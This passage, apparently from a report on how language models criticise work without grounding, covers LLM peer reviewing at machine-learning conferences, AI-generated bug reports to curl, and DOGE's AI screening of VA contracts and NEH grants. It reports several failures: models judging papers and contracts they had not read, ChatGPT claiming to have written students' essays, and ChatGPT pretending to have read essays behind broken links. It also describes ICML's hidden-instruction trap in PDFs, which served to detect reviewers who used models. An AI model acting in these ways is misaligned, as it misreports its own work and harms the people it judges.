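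For ICLR 2025, the weaknesses section of a human review contained an average of 9.1 such terms for good papers and 13.7 for weak ones, a rise of 50%. In GPT-4o's reviews, the average rose from 3.70 to 3.91, or 5.7%. GPT-4o also praised weak papers about as much as good ones, while human reviewers praised them much less. Li, Xiao and colleagues report similar patterns for the other four models they tested and for other years.

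This suggests weak grounding. A critic that bases its complaints on faults it has found should complain more about a paper with more faults. If its weaknesses section stays the same whatever the paper is like, the critic may be writing from habit or from expectations about the field.

But lists of the same length for good and bad papers don't prove that the criticisms are ungrounded. A model might always write four complaints because that is its usual number for the field, and choose the four worst faults each time. The list for a good paper might then include a small sample and a missing citation, while the list for a bad one might include a missing comparison group and a wrong formula. Counting technical terms can't distinguish the two lists either, because a very serious criticism, such as "the authors tested the model on its own training data", may contain few of them.

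The same people wrote the human reviews and gave the scores that made a paper count as good or weak. A reviewer who gives a low score has to justify it, so the human figures were almost guaranteed to show some increase in criticism for weak papers. An increase in a model's criticism would not show that its complaints were grounded. A model could write more about papers with clumsy English, and so look sensitive to quality, while inventing every fault.

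ReviewCritique provides more direct evidence because experts labeled which review sentences were deficient. The models gave accepted papers an average score of 7.43 out of 10 and rejected papers 7.47, while human reviewers gave them 6.41 and 4.81. In the models' reviews, 17.7% of sentences about accepted papers were deficient, compared with 10.1% for rejected papers. In human reviews, the share was slightly lower for accepted papers.

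As an earlier section explained, this is expected of any critic whose habits don't change. Du and colleagues similarly suggest that the models made much the same superficial complaints about every paper, and that these were more often wrong about the better ones. With only ten accepted and ten rejected papers, a few unusual ones could have produced the difference. Some of the deficiencies, such as repetition, also had nothing to do with criticism. But misunderstandings and demands outside the paper's scope were both more common in the reviews of accepted papers, as this explanation predicts.

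### Judgements that need field knowledge

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the largest group of comments on the models' weaknesses (54 of 260) concerned the norms of a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but dismissed the criticism as irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

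The model's claims about the paper were grounded, but it assumed that a paper of this kind *should* contain those details. That assumption was false by the standards of the field, and nothing in the submission would have corrected it. An outsider may be right that particle physics documents too little, but that is a criticism of the field, and an author can't fix it in a revision.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a similar division when it compared four versions of a Claude reviewer with human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students. The Claude reviewers caught errors in code and statistical inference that people had often missed. They consistently did worse than people at interpreting the statistics, suggesting how to improve a model, and applying knowledge of the subject.

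Programmers rely on background knowledge too. The code judges described earlier rejected some correct functions because elements were missing from the excerpt, but a Java programmer would have recognised those elements as part of the standard library.

Another way to test a verdict is to see what later happens to the work. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from seven finance meetings held in 2024, after its training data ended. It scored each paper for originality, significance, correctness and clarity of writing, and gave an overall score. The researchers then checked which of the papers the three leading finance journals had published within two years.

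A paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals. The correctness and exposition scores each predicted publication, but the originality and significance scores did not and had slightly negative coefficients. GPT-4o had been given the authors' names, but the result held after Lu and colleagues controlled for the authors' universities and publication records. When asked whether a paper had been published, the model usually answered that it didn't know.

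They conclude that a model can judge whether research is correct but not whether it matters, because a reader can check correctness against the paper itself, while originality depends on where the paper stands in a changing literature. They also gave GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance, but the guide didn't give the model the knowledge it needed to judge importance. The model's scores for originality and significance still predicted nothing, and its overall score stopped predicting publication.

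Only 18 of the 276 papers were published in one of the three journals, so a 44% increase would raise a paper's chance from 6.5% to 9.4%. The evidence that GPT-5 shows the same split is weaker. Its significance score wasn't a statistically significant predictor, but the estimated effect was more than half that of its correctness score, and 18 published papers are too few to distinguish the two effects reliably.

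Publication is also an indirect check. A paper can miss the top three journals without containing an error, and a high score for correctness may partly reflect polish. Lu and colleagues compared scores with publication outcomes and didn't check the reasons in the reports. A model could predict publication fairly well while inventing some of the faults it lists, just as models that weren't given an image often gave the right diagnosis.

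### When model reviews beat paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) contains the strongest result in favour of model reviewers. Earlier comparisons often used whatever reviews a conference had published, some by overworked volunteers. King and Worthington used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts well to help academics improve their drafts. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their rapidPeer review as high or very high quality. Former editors of major journals told the researchers informally that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

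Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers under two conditions. In one, it received only the manuscript and the instructions the human reviewers had received. In the other, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each human review with a model review without being told which was which. It had already selected the topics that mattered for the paper, so it couldn't choose them to suit one of the reviews.

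The model reviews won by wide margins on every measure that King and Worthington constructed. Former journal editors, also judging blind, preferred them in a sample of the pairs. The researchers had expected the model to win only some of the comparisons. A model judge might like the way models write, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the human reviews rewritten in the model's style.

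Each review's claims were checked against the manuscript to count factual errors. The model reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human reviews, and they cited no fabricated sources. If that result holds up, a criticism in one of these model reviews is more likely to be correct than one from a paid expert.

An error count based on the manuscript can't settle a complaint like the one about the Marlow Scale. The human reviewers could also open supplementary files that the model didn't have, so a checker who used only the manuscript might mistake a correct remark about those files for an unsupported one. A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, since a review with a third of the error rate but three times as many claims would give the author just as many false ones to deal with.

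A further reason for caution about using a model as judge is that it can agree with experts on most single decisions and still be much more lenient with one reviewer than with another. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their expert study, in which a model decides whether a criticism is correct, significant and well evidenced. In tests, models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. Yet the automatic version passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53.4% and 50.2%. The automatic version uses 78 of the 82 papers, but that difference is too small to explain the gap for GPT-5.2.

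That doesn't overturn King and Worthington's result, since the editors' preference didn't depend on GPT-5.5. But an editor can prefer a thorough review without noticing that one of its criticisms is false.

Other comparisons of whole reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. In the first, which covered 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The second covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, and two editors who didn't know the source of each review preferred the models' reviews on five of seven criteria. Participants in a trial at the AAAI-26 conference also preferred model reviews on several criteria, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which a later section covers.

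King and Worthington's finding on errors is hard to reconcile with the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms incorrect or unclear, compared with 7.7% for the top-rated human and 20.9% for the lowest-rated. GPT-5.2's error rate was about two thirds that of the lowest-rated human, well above a third. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model the scientists rated and may make fewer mistakes. The papers also came from different fields, and the scientists counted only criticisms, while King and Worthington counted claims of every kind, including easy ones about what the paper does. Having specialists rate the criticisms in Opus 4.8's reviews one at a time, as the 45 scientists did for the older models, would help show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the counting method.

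## Observation of deployed reviewers and bug reporters

Conferences and software projects now receive a lot of criticism from language models, usually with no panel of experts to check it. Researchers have several estimates of how many reviews models write, but hardly any counts of the ungrounded criticism in them. The estimates don't measure ungrounded criticism, because a model's review may be fair and people may also write unfair reviews.

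### Who wrote the reviews at ICLR 2026?

In November 2025, Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran a detector over the public reviews for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 of them were fully AI-generated, which is 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews mentioned in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, which could be as little as light editing.

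To estimate the error rate, Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detector wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated. If it was as accurate in 2026, very few of the 15,899 reviews were written without AI help.

The 2022 reviews can't show how well the detector handles a review that a person wrote and a model then polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled polished reviews as written by a model. Pangram's detector has separate categories for edited text, but the company's control doesn't test whether it can tell heavy editing from full generation. The distinction matters because a reviewer who had a model rewrite clumsy English may have found every weakness without its help.

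The chairs of one NeurIPS track had doubts about Pangram's results on papers. According to NeurIPS, the detector gave 28.2% of 969 submissions a score of 100%, which the chairs found surprisingly high. That score means that every passage appeared to contain AI-generated text, which doesn't establish that a model wrote the paper.

ICLR's organisers used AI-text detectors cautiously, and in their retrospective they described the tools' accuracy as "far from perfect" (ICLR, 2026). They ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, only when both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then considered this along with other signs of a poor review. Under the policy ICLR restated in November 2025, reviewers are responsible for false claims whether or not they used AI.

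The organisers could check papers more directly than reviews. Many submissions cited works that don't exist, so software looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, and at least three people examined every paper with a flagged reference. False claims in reviews have no title to look up, and the retrospective gives no count of them.

Emi also found that the more AI text a review contained, the higher its score was. He takes this as a sign that reviewers let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since rewording alone shouldn't change a score. But reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient, or may review different papers. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, mentions earlier analyses that found AI reviews to be harsher. If Pangram's finding is right, most of the 15,899 reviews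 were probably not unfair attacks.

### The experiment that was already in the paper

The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a complaint from the same conference. Researchers withdrew a paper on adapting language models efficiently after four rejections. The reviews had objected that the paper left some methods unspecified and lacked experiments, including tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers replied that the main text and appendix clearly described both the methods and the experiments, and they accused the reviewers of letting AI write the reviews.

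*Efficient Fine-Tuning of Quantized Models via Adaptive Rank and Bitwidth* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a GSM8K result in the abstract of a version posted in May. The version submitted to ICLR may have differed, or the reviewers may have wanted a further GSM8K comparison. If neither is true, the objection is a clear case of reviewers not using evidence they had.

The error doesn't prove that a model wrote the reviews. Human reviewers also ask for things that are already in the paper, and in the expert check by Du and colleagues, they overlooked statements in the papers at least as often as models did.

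Another ICLR reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* suggests that a model failed to process the figures and mistook them for blank space. The complaint would then be a case of missing evidence, consistent with the experiments in which models commented on figures they hadn't received, but this is still a guess about how the review was produced.

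Such stories can't be turned into a rate. An author who receives a correct and damaging criticism has little reason to publicise it, and an author who receives unearned praise has even less. A handful of well-known cases could emerge even if only 1% of the 15,899 reviews contained a false criticism, since that would still be 159 reviews. The same handful could emerge if half of them did, because most of the authors might say nothing in public.

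### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes two reviewer policies tested at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. One banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but forbade asking a model for the paper's weaknesses.

Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference in ratings.

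The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to follow either. On 940 papers, they compared a reviewer under the ban with one under the permissive policy. Scores again barely differed, and area chairs rated the reviews about equally.

The experiment does not show that AI criticism is harmless. It varied permission to read and polish with a model, and AI criticism entered only where reviewers broke the rules or used gaps in them. If permission led 15% of reviewers to take weaknesses from a model, and each of them scored papers 0.4 points lower as a result, the average score would fall by 0.06, which is within the comparison's margin of error of about 0.07. The area chairs' ratings don't show that AI criticism is harmless either, because a review can look thorough and be wrong.

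Some reviewers used language models despite a ban, though estimates of how many depend heavily on the method. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how the organisers put an instruction that people couldn't see in each PDF, directing any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. This method detected 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban.

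In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram's detector classed 47.8% as AI-generated or mixed and the rest as human-written.

These figures measure different behaviour. The trap works only when a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and the phrases remain in the submitted review. The survey also counts reviewers who asked a model to explain an equation and wrote the whole review themselves. The detector responds to wording, so it can flag a review that a model polished even if the criticisms are the reviewer's own. None of them measures whether a criticism is correct.

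The survey is more relevant to the question because it asked what people used the models for. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 24.2% used one to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% used one to identify strengths or weaknesses. The rules prohibited both uses. They didn't mention checking technical correctness, which 40.7% reported using a model to do. Some reviewers said they felt the model had influenced their final judgement.

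Among reviewers who used models, 83.7% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. About one in six had therefore submitted a review with substantive claims they wouldn't fully stand behind. Reviewers who worked without a model weren't asked this question, so the survey can't show whether AI use made such claims more common.

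### A labelled AI review for every paper

The AAAI-26 conference attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues describe how they produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

The system used GPT-5 and took several precautions against ungrounded criticism. In early tests, the model had misread equations and tables in PDFs, so the developers also gave it a text version that preserved their structure. The model then examined the paper in five stages:

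- whether the evidence supports the paper's main story
- whether the presentation is clear
- whether the experiments are adequate
- whether the mathematics, algorithms, figures and tables are correct
- how significant the work is compared with earlier research

The model could run Python code when it checked the paper's experiments and correctness, and search the web when it judged significance. It then combined its findings into a draft, reread the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims and revised the review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject.

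A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, bias and revealed identities. It didn't have the papers, so if GPT-5 had overlooked an experiment and then missed its own mistake on rereading, o4-mini couldn't have caught it.

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2, and the table gives the difference between the average ratings.

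| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors in the paper | 0.67 better |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Made technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Respondents thus thought the AI reviews were better at finding mistakes but also somewhat more likely to contain mistakes of their own. The 0.22 is a difference in average ratings, not an error rate. It would arise, for example, if 11 in every 100 respondents moved from "disagree" to "agree" on whether the review contained technical errors. The survey didn't count the errors, and no independent expert checked the ones respondents reported. Authors whose papers have just been harshly criticized aren't neutral judges of whether the criticism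 is mistaken.

The averages also compare somewhat different groups of raters. Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. When Biswas and colleagues compared the groups separately, the differences between AI and human reviews were larger among authors. Participation was voluntary, and authors' responses about AI reviews covered at most 2.5% of the papers.

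Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it changed their view of the paper. Of the authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points missing from the human reviews, and 37.6% disagreed.

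In 320 written comments, factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints about the AI reviews. The errors included misread equations and tables, the problem the text version was meant to solve. The most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, much as in the expert studies described earlier.

Biswas and colleagues did count citation errors, checking all 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews. Every cited work existed, and the only clear mistake was a paper credited to the wrong venue. This suggests that web search can almost eliminate invented references. However, a review could still cite a real paper and wrongly claim that the submission fails to compare its method with that paper. The citation check would miss this error because it didn't include reading the submissions.

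They also tested the system on 783 errors planted in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model, so the extra stages helped with detection. They scored only whether each review mentioned the planted error, so they did not measure how many of the other complaints were false alarms.

### False vulnerability reports at curl

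Software maintainers have a stronger reason to check criticism than conference organisers do, because dismissing a real security hole can harm their users. The curl project maintains free software that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers examine each reported security hole and decide whether it is real, so they learn which criticisms were false, something AAAI's survey couldn't establish.

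Daniel Stenberg, who created and leads curl, describes the false reports in a talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some relied on made-up function names. Others warned about common functions in the C programming language, such as strcpy, which copies text from one place in memory to another.

The function strcpy copies text without checking whether it fits, and text that is too long can overwrite other data, sometimes letting an attacker take control. Thousands of published warnings describe this danger, so a model that finds strcpy in a program can write a plausible report of the overflow, its consequences and a fix without running anything. But the report is wrong if an earlier line already rejects text that is too long. The Python judge described earlier made the same kind of mistake when it ignored a check one line above the code it criticised.

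The maintainers have to do the work that the reporter skipped. They can identify an invented function in seconds by searching the source code, but to dismiss a complaint about strcpy, they may have to trace every route by which text can reach that line. The reports also tend to be long and elaborate, so they take longer to read. According to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, seven experienced maintainers handled security reports when the project was receiving three or four a week.

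In his weekly email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg wrote that six reports had arrived that week, two of them "clearly just AI slop", and that he had spent many hours looking into possible security issues. A month later, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in his email of January 16, 2026 that handling them "took a good while". None turned out to be a vulnerability, but some identified real bugs, so not all seven reported invented faults.

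The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding security holes, says the scheme had paid over $90,000 for 81 discoveries in seven years. That is about $1,100 each, so a sender with a 1% chance of being right could expect to earn about $11 from a report that cost almost nothing to produce, and lost nothing if it was false. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for models in tests that don't penalise wrong answers, but here it applied to the people using the models. The project also introduced a penalty. In a notice quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, it warns people who waste the maintainers' time that "we will ban you and ridicule you in public".

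### The AI reports that curl confirmed

Useful AI reports arrived alongside the false ones. In mid-December 2025, all three confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* also quotes a Swedish news site's report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg described both the flood of poor reports and how AI tools could find flaws that other tools had missed.

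On April 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote in an email, "The time when we suffer from large amounts of AI slop is gone." A new report was then arriving every 20 hours on average. According to a summary of his post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the project confirmed about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. In May, he estimated in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had led to the discovery of a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

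The people and tools behind the reports had changed. The false reports typically came from chatbots, and their senders evidently hadn't checked them. Stenberg credits many of the later reports to security researchers who use AI "extensively and effectively". Some came from systems built to analyse code, and AISLE says its own system found five of the published vulnerabilities. In June, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. The project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026.

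The models also got better and the bounty ended in the same months, which makes it hard to say what improved the reports. The end of the bounty can't explain the good AI reports, since the three vulnerabilities from December date from when the project still paid. It may well explain why the bad ones became rare, but better models may also explain that.

The maintainers also had to infer which reports came from AI. An invented function name is a clear sign of AI, but a correct AI report that a specialist had checked and shortened could easily pass as human work. In the early period, they may therefore have noticed AI mainly when it failed, and the AI reports as a whole may have been better than they seemed.

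More recent figures separate vulnerabilities from other bugs. In one batch of AI-generated reports, Stenberg (2026) found that 11% described vulnerabilities and 80% described something that was "just a bug", leaving about 9% that were neither. Among ordinary reports earlier in the year, 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities and about 43% were just bugs, leaving roughly two fifths that were neither. Some of these may have been duplicates, as etn.se's *New problem* reports that people now sometimes send in the same flaw several days in a row.

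The 9% is the closest of curl's figures to a rate of invented faults, and it is only an upper limit for one batch. It is a share of the reports, not a false alarm rate, which would require knowing how much sound code the tools had examined without reporting a fault. The same information is missing for the automated reviewers that curl runs on proposed code changes. Stenberg writes that they regularly point out problems worth fixing and that the code would be worse without them, which shows that they are useful but not how often they are wrong.

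Stenberg judged the reports in the batch to be of high quality but said they far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. The model had usually found a real defect, then wrongly claimed that it put users at risk. A working demonstration of an attack would test that claim. Without one, the maintainers have to determine the risk themselves. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

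## Individual cases: contracts, grants, students and named people

People whose contract, grant or essay a model has judged often never see the criticism, because it sits in a spreadsheet or someone else's inbox. They therefore can't check it the way curl's maintainers can check a false report against the source code. A few cases from 2023 to 2025 are documented well enough to show what the model received, what it answered and what people then did.

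### A contract with every field "not found"

In early 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work there on March 17. He came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. By his second day, he had a first version of a tool that used OpenAI's models to pick out contracts to cancel. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its findings that June.

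The tool made two passes over each contract. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica points out that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one the VA was already paying for.

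For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and still labeled it munchable. Its stated reason was a lack of evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts staff use to reposition patients, described in the contract as "critical safety devices".

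The model had no evidence in this case, and its output stated this explicitly. The 10,000-character limit may not be the cause. A contract number usually appears near the top, so a model that couldn't find one may have received no readable text at all. Either way, it should have answered that it couldn't tell. But Lavingia had told the model to munch anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and under that rule missing text counts against the contract.

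The prompt also told the model to flag contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it flagged very few on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were very unlikely to contain such information. The missing pages made the first charge more likely, because a contract needed evidence of patient care to escape it, but made a DEI flag less likely, because the model needed evidence of DEI to raise one. Defaulting to the verdict that requires no evidence may partly explain the earlier puzzle of why models are sometimes harsh and sometimes kind about things they haven't seen.

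Other verdicts depended on knowledge the model lacked. It flagged a contract for internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that VA staff could probably do the work themselves. The first point is grounded, since a data connection isn't clinical care. The second requires knowing what the VA's staff can do and whether the VA can hire more. Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration was aiming to cut around 80,000 VA jobs. In about a third of its flags, the model gave as a reason that the work could be done in-house.

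Sorting the list by value would have made some of the errors easy to spot, because the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values.

ProPublica also found that every clarification in the prompt that was based on past errors addressed contracts the tool had failed to flag. Revising a critic only to correct what it missed makes it harsher each time. Lavingia thought somebody at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough".

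The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't establish that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts, and a random selection of 600 would have included about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts. Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not published a reliable list. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancellations and said the VA's own lists contained significant errors.

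Lavingia and the VA say that people reviewed every contract before ending it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. How much protection the review gave depends on whether the reviewers read the whole contract or only the model's reason. VA employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. During cuts made before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

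### Does this grant relate "at all" to DEI?

In early April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and philosophy. Scholars and their associations sued. This is the best documented of the cases because Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

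NEH staff had already rated each grant high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency, then pasted the short description of each "not applicable" grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

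ChatGPT said yes to all four of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason | Does the description support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It shares "underrepresented voices" | Yes, on a broad reading of DEI |
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | It offers insight into "Jewish thought" | The fact is right, but the link to DEI is thin |
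| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials, "#DEI" | The fact is right, but there is no link to DEI |
| Digitising old medical books with paper flaps so that the flaps still work on screen | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" | No |

Only the reason for the flap books clearly misstates the project. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, agreed in his testimony that it "mischaracterizes the grant". The other reasons are based on something true, but stretched to fit the question. Because the prompt included the words "at all" and no definition of DEI, "yes" is a defensible answer for the newspapers and perhaps for many other humanities projects. Much of the fault therefore lies in the question, and reading the full applications would not have fixed it.

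The grants Fox asked about were also the least likely to deserve a "yes", because the agency's staff had already found no connection. As the earlier calculation showed, even a fairly careful critic produces mostly false reports when real cases are rare.

Judge McMahon suggests in an aside that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but nobody tested it. If Fox started a new chat for each grant, ChatGPT may not have seen the earlier requests. The phrase "at all" could explain most of the answers by itself. Running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and the question "Is this the project's main subject?" could test this.

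It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome. McDonald, who didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, wrote to him on April 1 that a project should keep its money if the stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this advice. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration survived.

ChatGPT probably played a smaller part in the terminations than Ascher (2026) suggests in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs "wholesale" as the basis for the terminations, but the final lists also drew on the staff's ratings, and Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "equality" before he first met the agency's leaders. So few grants were spared that most would probably have ended without ChatGPT.

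The scholars had no chance to point out mistakes in the reasons. The termination letter that McMahon reproduces is a form letter about the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and contains nothing about the individual project. The researchers who withdrew their ICLR paper could at least read the reviews and reply.

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on whether ChatGPT described the projects accurately. Its answers mattered as evidence of motive, and even an accurate answer could be an unlawful reason for ending a grant. Ascher gives the example of a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 killing of Black Americans in Louisiana. ChatGPT flagged the film because it "explores a historical event that significantly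 impacted Black civil rights".

The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided "context". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* shows that the government appealed on July 6 and that the case was still open in late August.

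### A class accused on ChatGPT's word

In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It replied that it had, and he emailed the class. Reports differ on the penalty. The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism* says large parts of the class were to get a zero, while NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments* says everyone was to get an incomplete.

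ChatGPT had the essays, but to say how they came to exist, it would have needed a record of its conversations with other users, which it couldn't consult. Detectors such as Pangram's look for the statistical traces that machine writing can leave in a text, but a chatbot answering a plain question doesn't run such a test. Even specialised tools were weak at the time. Fortune (2023) reported that a team at Temple University had tested the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, and found it "incredibly inaccurate", though it did best at confirming human work.

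Reddit users said that ChatGPT almost always answered yes when asked if it had written something, according to radio station KPEL 96.5. If so, its answer was worthless as evidence. The instructor could have checked this in a minute by pasting in his own writing. One Reddit user ran a similar test by asking ChatGPT whether it had written the instructor's email.

The students had better evidence than the instructor did. KPEL quotes a Reddit post by someone who had spoken to three of them and said they had timestamped drafts in Google Docs. A series of drafts that grows over several days is hard to fake and bears directly on who wrote the essay. According to the post, which gives only one side of the dispute, the instructor ignored their emails and replied only in the grading software, where he wrote that he didn't grade AI work.

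The outcome was milder than the headlines suggested. Texas A&M University-Commerce stated that no student failed the class or missed graduation because of the accusation. Some received a temporary "X" grade (incomplete) while the instructor looked into their work. By the time of the statement, the university had cleared several students, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The instructor later reversed his position, according to local public radio station KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

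One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course. If he had used it for the final assignment, the accusation against him was true, though it was no better grounded than the others. His case makes Fortune's summary, that the professor "wrongly accused an entire class", a little too strong. A true accusation among false ones can make a bad method look better than it is, especially to the person using it, because that person tends to remember the confession.

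### Essays behind a link

The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. She published the conversation as screenshots in *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025). She began to doubt that ChatGPT was reading the essays when it quoted lines she hadn't written and responded to broken links as if it had opened them. Eventually it became obvious that ChatGPT hadn't read them.

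The model needed the text of the essays to help the writer choose among them. Recommending some essays also means judging the others to be weaker, and the model did this without the text. A writer who followed such advice could leave out her best work and never learn that the model hadn't read it.

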